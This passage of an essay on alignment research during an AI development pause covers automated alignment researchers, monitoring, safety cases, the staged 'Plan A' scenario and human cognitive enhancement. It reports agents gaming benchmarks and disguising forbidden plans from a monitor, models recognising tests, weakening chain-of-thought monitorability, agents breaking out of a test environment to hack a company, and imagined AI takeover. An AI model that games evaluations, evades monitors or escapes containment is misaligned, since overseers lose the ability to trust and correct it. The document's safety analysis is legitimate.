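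The fear of breakthroughs is reasonable, because alignment research and capability research overlap. Belrose calls the two "almost inseparable". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made language models less harmful and also much more useful. Automated research makes the overlap harder to police. A system that invents training methods, tries them and keeps the ones that raise a safety score could do the same with a score for programming ability. Inspectors would have to know which score the system was optimizing, because they couldn't tell the difference from computing power alone.

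ControlAI's plan would move the riskiest work to one international laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Miotti says the laboratory would work under national-security protection, do more advanced research than private companies could, and share the benefits with member countries after proving them safe. This would give inspectors fewer places to watch, but it would also concentrate the most powerful AI in one institution. Carlsmith considers concentration of power one of the most serious ways restraint could do harm.

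### Failures that automated researchers have reduced

Recent experiments give some idea of what automated researchers could do during a pause. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure. They include deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). For each failure, the team picked a small open model to improve.

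An experiment began with four AI agents surveying the published research. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel through the same cycle:

1. Each one proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. AI monitors checked the code. They rejected methods that used benchmark data, copied the behaviour of a stronger model or differed from the description.
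3. The approved program trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the result went to a forum that all five researchers could read.

The cycle repeated for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that the method closed:

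(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The team combined scores on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%, while one that closed 60% on one and none on the other would score zero. The team also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

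For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool that simulates scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. But when the researchers optimized for only one benchmark, the results didn't generalize.

The methods reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. For example, when the team tested how much different parts of its system mattered for sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

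The team also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. These researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

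Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the automated researchers could try repeatedly. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement errors followed a bell curve, the highest score would typically exceed the true value by more than two and a half standard deviations. The people in the study also may not have been the strongest alignment researchers. The comparison shows that a cheap automated search can beat a day's unrevised work by experienced people, but not that machines are better alignment researchers.

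The automated researchers did about as well in thirty runs that started from a human idea as in thirty where they chose their own. They still drew on human knowledge, because every run began with a review of the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on a published approach. When the team removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this comparison used only one run of each kind. The experiment therefore shows that AI can apply and tune existing ideas quickly, but a mature science may also need ideas that aren't in the literature.

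Both sides of the pause debate can cite the study. Much of the improvement came on small models that already existed, so alignment work can continue without a more powerful model to study. But the researcher was Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody would have had an automated researcher of that quality if development had stopped at GPT-4.

A smaller experiment more closely resembled how a developer might align a new model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used around 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but Petri was both the target and the final test. The two models were also close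 in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general capability index, so the result is only weak evidence about aligning a system far more capable than the researcher.

A monitor that read the automated researchers' actions and written reasoning after each run found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it imitated the benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

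They also warn that harder problems will take longer. Their system could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Some failures may appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to observe them reliably. In that case, alignment could keep improving but fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### The same model on open questions

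Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. It couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission:

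| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores were clear rejections. The agent did all the engineering without human help, and the directions it first proposed were close to the original authors'. But it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. In both runs it abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours, then finished early with more than half of its budget for running the model unspent.

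The agent also had plenty of warning. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision. The reviews from its own helper agent never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats, when it should have redesigned the study.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The results date from mid-2026 and may not hold for long, and the team plans to test newer models, including Opus 5.

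The questions demanded the kind of judgement that alignment research needs, though they weren't specifically about alignment. Someone has to decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when an approach has failed. If AI systems can't do this, automation would speed up the testing of ideas during a pause, but people would still have to direct most of the research. A short pause could then produce many small improvements but little progress on the theory.

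### When nobody can check the answer

AIs that are better at research would bring a different problem. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next, until humans hand over most of the research. At every step, the researchers produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next system is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work.

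The danger comes from tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers on such tasks removes only the errors they notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. In one example from the paper, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Later, the arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

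Correct findings can still lead to a false conclusion if researchers wrongly assume they are independent. Suppose a misaligned system has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it will pass all five about once in 3,125 attempts. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the system can recognise tests in general, in which case it passes every one. Its chance of passing all five rises to about one in ten, so researchers who assumed independence would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 300. Automated research makes such shared weaknesses more likely, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

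Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had risen from 2% to 20.6%. Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret, though it doesn't by itself show that a model is hiding anything. Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, known as its chain of thought. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning this reasoning had become less useful for detecting misconduct. Chen and colleagues relied on reading the chain of thought to catch cheating, so a decline in monitorability would weaken one of the safeguards in automated research.

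In much of science, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, but experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity later led the field to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this process, because researchers may discover a mistake only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. A pause would give researchers more time to find errors before deployment, but not a safe way to observe how a superintelligence behaves.

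The paper discusses two possible solutions. Researchers could train AI on problems whose answers people can check, and hope that its good judgement carries over to problems they can't check. They would have to predict how well it carries over, because they couldn't measure this directly. They could also divide a hard question into parts that people can check, or have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. They would still need a way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same hidden weakness.

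Some of this work could proceed during a halt. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which new failures will appear in the next generation of AI, using only what researchers knew about the previous one. The model would practice on past generations. Its forecasts would be an early version of the predictions that a mature science needs, and researchers could count its mistakes. But accurate forecasts about past models would not guarantee accurate forecasts about superintelligence, because the step to superintelligence might bring changes unlike those between any earlier generations.

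### Whether alignment is possible at all

Some critics, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, doubt that anyone could ever reliably control a superintelligence. One argument for this view uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. If "is aligned" is such a property, no test could correctly classify every possible AI.

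The usual reply is that engineers don't need to classify every possible program, because they can choose to build ones they know how to analyse. Miotti gives the example of engineers using mathematical proofs of correctness for some military helicopter and nuclear software. He adds that a proof can be useful even if it covers only the core of a system, or holds only under certain conditions, such as limited computing power and no internet access.

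This answers the argument from Rice's theorem. But a proof only shows that a program meets a specification, and nobody knows how to write a precise specification of what people want from a superintelligence. Nobody has proved that it can't be done, either. Researchers might therefore reach the end of a long pause without a solution and still not know whether alignment is impossible or just needs more time. Governments would then have to decide whether to extend the pause, make it permanent or accept the remaining risk.

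## Raising AI capability in stages, with checks at each stage

After a long halt, governments face one enormous decision about whether to resume AI development. Raising capability in stages divides that decision into smaller ones, one at each safety check. It also gives researchers fairly recent models to work on throughout, which answers much of Belrose's objection to pauses, and lets AI systems do a growing share of the research.

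The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo leads. The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario describes Plan A, the course the project recommends to governments. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

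### The timetable of Plan A

In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China intervene and delay it by ten years.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two governments agree to a slowdown that each can verify. AI development stops for about six months while they set up the inspections. |
| Early 2030s | Development resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and the same rate. |
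| Around 2035 | Capability growth almost stops, at the point where AIs match top human experts on nearly all tasks. |
| 2035 to 2040 | AIs at that level work on alignment. By 2038, researchers have a standard procedure for training an AI to be honest. |
| 2040 | Governments hand some of their powers to AIs they trust, and superintelligence follows. |

Companies keep competing for customers throughout, but they have to publish their frontier research, including training methods and alignment techniques. Conversations with customers stay private. The authors hope that outside scientists would spot dangerous practices sooner, and that companies would race less for better algorithms if they had to share them. They advise against publishing the models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because anyone with a copy could strip out its safeguards.

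Plan A centres on a long stop around 2035. It forecasts that, on the default course, superintelligence would arrive only two months after AIs that match top experts. The plan stretches those two months to about five years.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says its authors don't want to stretch the process to fifty years because the deal might collapse or a secret project might catch up. They estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a government secretly using those chips would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level of AI capability. They consider a complete stop, Plan S, the best alternative, but doubt it would last.

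In the scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and AI cures various diseases. Bostrom's main reason for hurrying is that people die while they wait. Medicine from expert-level AI could prevent many of those deaths, so a longer pause would be easier to justify at that level.

### From honest experts to systems people can prove things about

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes how alignment would develop over the 2030s. At first, developers would assume their systems may be misaligned, and would monitor and restrict them so that the systems can't do serious harm even if they try.

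While those restrictions are in place, researchers try to make the systems honest. They change the training, observe how the AI's behaviour changes and use interpretability to examine its internal reasoning. Some of this work is already familiar, but Kokotajlo thinks competition prevents companies from doing it properly. For example, some of the coding tasks that companies train models on have no legitimate solution, so a model can earn reward on them only by cheating. With more time, a company could find and remove these tasks.

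More time would also let developers accept less efficient designs, such as models with a readable chain of thought. A model that passed its thoughts forward in an internal code, sometimes called "neuralese", would be harder to monitor, but Kokotajlo supposes it might be five times as efficient. A company in a close race could hardly refuse that advantage unless it and its competitors were under the same capability ceiling.

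He thinks this stage might take a couple of years with heavy investment. It would produce expert-level AIs that avoid lying and work towards the goals people give them, along with textbooks explaining how training made them that way. He calls their alignment "non-robust" because, although it would hold in the situations researchers had studied, nobody could prove that it would hold in every new situation, or that AIs designed by these AIs would share it.

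In the next stage, huge numbers of these AIs work on the remaining problem. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, and finds it plausible that they could solve it in a few years. He doubts that human researchers alone could do it in ten.

How much the AIs' speed helps depends on how much of the research consists of experiments. Suppose the work requires 100 years of thinking and 4 years of experiments, all in sequence. AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed would finish the thinking in 1 year, but the experiments would still take 4, for a total of 5 years, about as long as Plan A allows. Doubling the AIs' speed would save only six months. If the experiments took 10 years, the work could not be finished on time, however many AIs worked on it.

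The goal is an AI whose good behaviour people can prove, or at least understand from the ground up. It might not be a neural network. Kokotajlo admits that no robust solution may exist. In that case, he says, the countries could keep extending the pause, because nothing in the plan forces them to continue to superintelligence. That is true on paper, but an extension would also prolong the risks of collapse and secret projects that led to the 2040 target.

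### What a scenario can show

Alexander explains that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as the authors would expect, which includes trying to thwart America when it has a reason to.

A scenario written year by year can show that a plan's steps fit together. In this one, mass alignment research needs honest AIs, making AIs honest takes years, and getting those years depends on a deal that each side can check. Writing out the steps should expose any that depend on something nobody has provided, but it can't show that they would work. The scenario assumes that researchers learn to train honesty by 2038, just as Binder's formula assumes a rate of safety progress.

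Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. If it did happen, Kokotajlo would still expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Overall, he expects that people won't solve alignment in time.

The authors also test their ideas in tabletop games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten of their roughly 100 games began with America and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average. In about two of them, however, governments restricted computing power without being able to see what companies used it for. They kept lowering the limits, so few researchers could work with AIs, and alignment made little progress for several years. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, developers rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took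 over.

These games resemble the case of slow safety progress in Carlsmith's model, in which a delay postpones the danger but barely reduces it. The games may show how officials would behave under pressure, but they provide no evidence about how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

### Where to stop climbing

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, have also drafted an alignment roadmap to accompany it. They describe the draft as very rough and closer to internal notes than to a finished product. It assumes that one responsible company leads its competitors by between one month and a year, a much worse situation than Plan A. Greenblatt and Larsen think AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice, because it would have so little time. But their reasoning about where to pause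 also applies to a plan that allows years.

They would normally pause when AIs become just capable enough to take over AI development and the accompanying safety work. They call this threshold Min-H, for "minimum handoff". It depends only on capability, so a badly misaligned system can reach it. They would use the pause to find out whether the system is aligned, correct it if it isn't, and improve any skills it still lacks for safety work.

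Stopping much earlier would be wasteful, because a month's pause produces more safety research when AIs are more capable. As a made-up example, suppose a company can stop for six months. If it stops when AIs triple the speed of safety research, it gets 18 months' worth of work. If it waits until they make research 20 times faster, it gets ten years' worth. Later systems are also more like the ones researchers ultimately need to understand, which is why Bostrom expects a safety windfall.

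Until people trust the AIs, they have to check the AIs' research before acting on it. Greenblatt and Larsen think human understanding would soon become the bottleneck, so making the AIs much more capable would make them more dangerous without producing much more research that anyone could safely use.

Some circumstances would justify stopping sooner:

- Containment might stop working before AIs reach the threshold. With only months to spend, Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some of this risk to save time for the final preparations.
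- A company with a long lead could afford to pause more than once.
- Competitors might depend on stolen models and algorithms. Slowing down would then cost the leader little, because it would slow the thieves as well.

Other circumstances would justify continuing past it. Developers might be confident that they had a method to prevent scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) in more capable systems. The AIs' ability, rather than human understanding, might be limiting the developers' research while containment still worked. Developers might also need stronger AI for a different exit, such as whole brain emulation.

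Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse than this. They think companies will raise capability too quickly and never deliberately decide to hand over control. Instead, they expect people to become too slow to follow what their AIs are doing. Carlsmith's point that a plan needs a condition for continuing also applies here, because a company that hasn't decided what would justify a handoff may hand over control without noticing.

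### Handoff and the basin of good deference

In the roadmap, a handoff means that AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, deal with outside threats such as competitors, and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Larsen would hand off at the threshold, once the AIs seem sufficiently aligned, because AIs that can do all the relevant work would probably manage it better than people, who think far more slowly.

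For this to go well, each AI can be imperfect, as long as it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it creates are more aligned, wiser and more competent at managing the situation. Greenblatt calls the set of such AIs the "basin of good deference". The name compares the improvement from one AI to the next to water in a valley, which runs towards the bottom wherever it starts.

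A toy calculation shows how a basin works. Let f be how flawed an AI is as a guardian of its successors, from 0 (no flaws) to 1 (complete failure), and suppose the next generation's f is 5 × f². The edge of the basin is then at f = 0.2, below which flaws shrink with each generation.

| Generation | AI that starts just inside | AI that starts just outside |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Second | 0.18 | 0.22 |
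| Fourth | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Sixth | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The two AIs start out almost identical, and most tests couldn't tell them apart, but one's successors become nearly perfect while the other's fail almost completely. A developer would need either a very precise test or an AI that starts well within the range that leads to the good outcome.

No one knows whether real AIs have such a basin, or how wide it might be. One reason for hope is that an AI that sincerely wants to stay safe would look for its own faults and ask for help with them. Greenblatt and Larsen tentatively aim for an AI that follows instructions from the proper authorities and doesn't resist correction, so people could repair some of the flaws they missed. But an AI can't deliberately correct something it doesn't recognise as a fault, and its successors may learn that fault from it. A misaligned AI might also build its own aims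 into the next model on purpose, which the roadmap ranks as the most important threat to guard against before a handoff.

The handoff in Plan A is more limited and happens under less pressure. Alexander describes AIs having the final say over matters such as using nuclear weapons, while leaders, elected or not, continue to run everyday policy. An aligned AI could then refuse to help with a coup or an unprovoked attack. The AIs wouldn't have to build superintelligence immediately. If they said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he thinks people should let them take that long.

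### Building a safety case

Each of these steps requires a decision about whether a system is safe enough, and a safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training runs. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer might make.

| Argument | What the developer claims | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
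| Inability | The system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. | Tests may miss some abilities, especially if the system hides them. |
| Control | The safeguards would stop it even if it tried. | A capable system may find a method that the testers didn't consider. |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't. | Good behaviour in tests may not continue outside them. |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. | Somebody first has to establish that the advisers deserve trust. |

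A developer following Plan A would move down this table as its AIs become more capable. It would rely on inability for the weakest systems and on control for expert-level AIs that researchers are still trying to make honest. It would need trustworthiness for mass alignment research, since people can't check every result from a billion researchers, and deference for handoff.

A safety case for a training run is harder to write than one for releasing a finished model, because the system doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier models and predict how the new one will differ. Small increases in capability make this easier, because a slightly more capable model is less likely to differ from its predecessor in unexpected ways. But the developer can't know which increases are small enough without a theory. For instance, two models with similar test scores might differ greatly in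 their ability to recognise when they are being tested.

The roadmap suggests several sources of evidence. Researchers can measure whether safeguards work by asking an AI to defeat them, which only requires an estimate of what the AI can do. They can also test its behaviour on many kinds of tasks, train it on some of them, and check whether its behaviour improves on the rest. To study scheming, they can deliberately create misaligned models and see which methods detect or correct the misalignment. However, these models may not resemble one that develops its aims by accident and has a reason to hide them.

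By 2037, the AIs in the scenario are also tested with reliable lie detectors. These would help catch deliberate deception, but an AI that sincerely but wrongly believed it was aligned could pass every time.

### Proof as a check

A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than any number of tests, because it can cover situations that nobody has tried. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out a general scheme for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

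- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states, also in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

For an AI that flies a delivery drone, the world model would include the drone's mechanics and the range of possible winds. The specification might require the drone to stay at least 20 metres from buildings. The verifier might then prove that the chance of breaking this rule on any flight is below one in a million.

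That figure is only as reliable as the world model. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that would make the drone crash, such as ice on the rotors, the proof can't support a claim of much better than 99% safety, however good the verifier is.

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be non-agentic, meaning it would have no goals of its own. One component would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show its uncertainty. People could ask the system how likely another AI's planned action was to cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues seek safety through a predictor that is honest and has no stake in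 the consequences of its answers.

Such a predictor would avoid some of the dangers of an AI agent if people trained it so that it had no reason to seek power. It would be most useful for questions that people can't answer, but its honesty would also be hardest to check on those questions. Connecting it to a program that acted on its answers would turn the combined system into an agent.

The proofs that exist so far cover much simpler systems. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. One property was that a network would give a particular kind of advice whenever another aircraft was in a specified position. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, whereas the largest language models have hundreds of billions of adjustable connections or more. The helicopter software that Miotti mentions was also easier to verify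 because human engineers wrote it and knew what each part was for.

A worse difficulty than size may be that nobody has a world model that could predict how a superintelligence's actions would affect human bodies, markets and governments, or a specification of what people would accept. A proof about the drone can use a distance in metres, but "do not harm humanity" has no comparable definition. Supporters can reply that proofs would still be valuable for limited tasks, such as operating a power grid or writing secure software. That is a good reason to develop them, but Plan A also needs AIs to do general-purpose research, which these proofs wouldn't cover.

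Plan A would leave the difficult proofs to a large number of expert AIs. These AIs would be proving the safety of systems they had designed themselves, but a simple program can check every line of a proof, however untrustworthy its author. However, no program can check in the same way whether a world model matches reality or whether a specification captures what people meant. An AI that wanted to mislead its makers could put the deception in the world model or the specification and attach a flawless proof.

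### Who approves the next step

Kokotajlo thinks containing human-level AIs is feasible because the checks "bottom out in human judgement". An expert can look at what such an AI did and say what it should have done. This is why Plan A has its long stop at the expert level. Beyond that level, experts might no longer recognise the right answer, so developers have to learn whether their AIs can be trusted before going past it.

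Human judgement can also fail earlier. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. He worries most about the first years of the deal, when regulators and scientists have little experience. Kokotajlo says researchers at MIRI expect Plan A to fail in much the same way. They think officials would approve AIs that only seemed aligned, and the world would never get the honest experts that the later stages depend on.

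Raising capability in smaller steps makes a mistake less likely at each step, but there are more steps at which to make one. If a programme has five steps and regulators have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system at each, the chance of at least one mistake is 23%. With ten smaller steps, the overall chance falls to 18% if the chance at each step is 2%, but rises to 26% if it is 3%. Adding steps reduces the overall risk only if the risk at each step falls faster than the number of steps grows.

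Publishing the research is Plan A's main protection against bad approvals. Independent scientists and rival governments could examine the same evidence and object. But the plan has no global regulator, so each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries that disagreed with its decisions would have to persuade or threaten it. Kokotajlo expects this to be messy, at least at first.

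Companies might not slow down even after clear warnings. In one of the tabletop games, AIs at several companies openly warned that they might not be able to align the next generation and recommended a pause. The people playing the chief executives ordered them to go faster because their competitors would. That game had no agreement like Plan A, which is meant to remove the pressure to compete. But if the agreement weakened, that pressure could return just when a failed check called for more time.

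### Skills that develop too late

An AI is ready for handoff only when its weakest relevant skill is good enough. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about open-ended conceptual work, such as philosophy and the harder parts of AI safety, where people struggle to tell good answers from bad ones. Training improves AIs fastest on tasks where their answers can be scored, so they may become excellent at AI engineering long before they are good at philosophy. The contrast between Claude Opus 4.8's results on measurable failures and its rejected papers fits this pattern, though the papers weren't about philosophy.

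If the gap between AIs' skills is large, developers who wait for the weakest skill will let the others advance much too far. By the time AIs could be trusted to judge whether their successors were safe, they might speed up AI development enormously and be far better than people at hacking or persuasion. Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge that this could make the acceleration at their threshold huge. Developers might avoid the problem by training the lagging skills separately, but they would need a way to measure progress in those skills.

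The roadmap offers some ideas for doing so. Experts could grade the AI's work, as they already do in peer review. Researchers could give it a question whose answer they had found but not yet published, which is how Kirgis and colleagues tested their agent. They could also remove an idea from a model, or train a model on texts that don't contain it, and see whether the model rediscovers it. All of these methods test for insights that people have already had, so they are less informative about whether an AI would notice a mistake that every human expert makes.

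Some of the questions have no agreed answers. According to Alexander, people would have to decide whether aligned AIs should obey their governments, follow the general will of humanity or search for moral truths of their own. More research might clarify that choice, but even AIs with a perfect record in engineering could give bad advice about it.

### Danger below the threshold

The argument for raising AI capability to the handoff threshold before pausing also depends on the premise, left mostly implicit in the roadmap, that getting there is fairly safe. In Carlsmith's terms, the safety range must already extend to expert-level AI, at least with strong containment.

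An incident in July 2026 makes this less certain. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had not expected such an egregious case of misalignment so soon. Plan A would give developers far stronger safeguards than OpenAI had, and much less reason to rush, but it would also have to contain far more capable systems. A billion expert-level AIs working a hundred times as fast as people might be dangerous together even if none was cleverer than the best human.

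A government with years available could set a lower limit on capability, stopping at AIs that are easier to contain, and raise it only after the safeguards had survived repeated attempts to defeat them. But weaker AIs would be worse at research, so the alignment work would take longer and people would have to do more of the difficult thinking.

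## Making human researchers smarter: genetic and clinical evidence

Plan A pauses AI development at expert level for several years because human experts can still judge what such a system does. The leaders of MIRI doubt that human judgement is good enough for alignment, and they would use a halt to improve it. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Nate Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment until they have enhanced their own cognitive ability.

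### The alchemy argument

Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that alignment looks solvable in principle, but that when today's researchers believe they have a solution, their belief is poor evidence that they do.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold, which takes nuclear physics, ought to feel different from thinking you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. Modern scientists also cling to pet theories until experiments force them to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failed experiment with superintelligence to kill everyone, so researchers would have to know beforehand that they were right.

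They cite Einstein as evidence that people can sometimes do this. He worked out general relativity from a few early hints, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalizing and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Such people would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident.

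That would help with the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, where automated research goes wrong because human reviewers share the same blind spots. But the careers of Newton and Einstein give some reason to doubt that intelligence cures overconfidence. Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein devoted much of his later life to a unified theory of physics that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people who are smarter still. Nobody has met such people, though, so the idea that they would have good judgement is a guess based on a handful of cases.

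Outsiders could test the guess by having enhanced researchers make predictions in fields where experiments could later check them, then comparing how confident the researchers were with how often they were right. A good record would be encouraging, but it would come from problems with checkable answers, and alignment may not have such answers.

MIRI's update also claims that enhancement would make a halt easier to end, because regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to resume AI development, while enhancement carries less risk and has clearer criteria for success. The criteria are clearer for the enhancement itself, since people can see whether someone solves harder problems than before. But officials would then have to decide whether to believe the enhanced researchers' solution to alignment, and they might be unable to check it.

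A commenter on the update rejects the premise that ordinary people can't solve alignment. The commenter estimates that only 10 to 20 people have tried original approaches, and that many of them share the same background assumptions. Physics once looked stuck for similar reasons, until someone dropped a wrong assumption. If a wrong assumption is also blocking alignment, a halt would be better used to recruit people who think differently, and recruiting could begin immediately.

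Yudkowsky and Soares call it very uncertain that enhancement would work in practice, but they present it as the most promising of several paths that don't rely on AI. They don't offer it as a way to survive 2028 or 2032. Enhanced researchers couldn't win a six-year race against AI companies, so the plan needs a halt to AI development first (MIRI has drafted a treaty for one), and then years or decades of work by many enhanced people.

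### Choosing among embryos

Companies already offer, for a fee, to help people having in vitro fertilization (IVF) choose embryos likely to become "intelligent" children (Ishii, 2026, *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*). A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer to the womb.

A polygenic score adds up the effects of many genetic variants. Researchers compare the DNA of many people to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait such as IQ. Each variant has very little effect, but together they predict some of the differences between people. If a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, its correlation with IQ is √0.10, or about 0.32.

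The expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos takes three steps to calculate:

1. The standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people differ, is 15 points. The differences that this score can predict have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points.
2. Embryos from the same parents are siblings, and only about half of the genetic variance in a population appears between siblings. That leaves 15 × √0.05, or 3.4 points.
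3. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain is therefore 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 IQ points.

The same method gives the other values in this table, in IQ points.

| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 5% | 10% | 16% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
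| 100 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 15 |

When embryos are selected for predicted intelligence, the benefit of having more to choose from soon levels off, and most patients can't expect as many as ten healthy ones. More accurate polygenic scores would increase the gain more, and disagreement about how accurate they can become explains much of the variation in published estimates of that gain.

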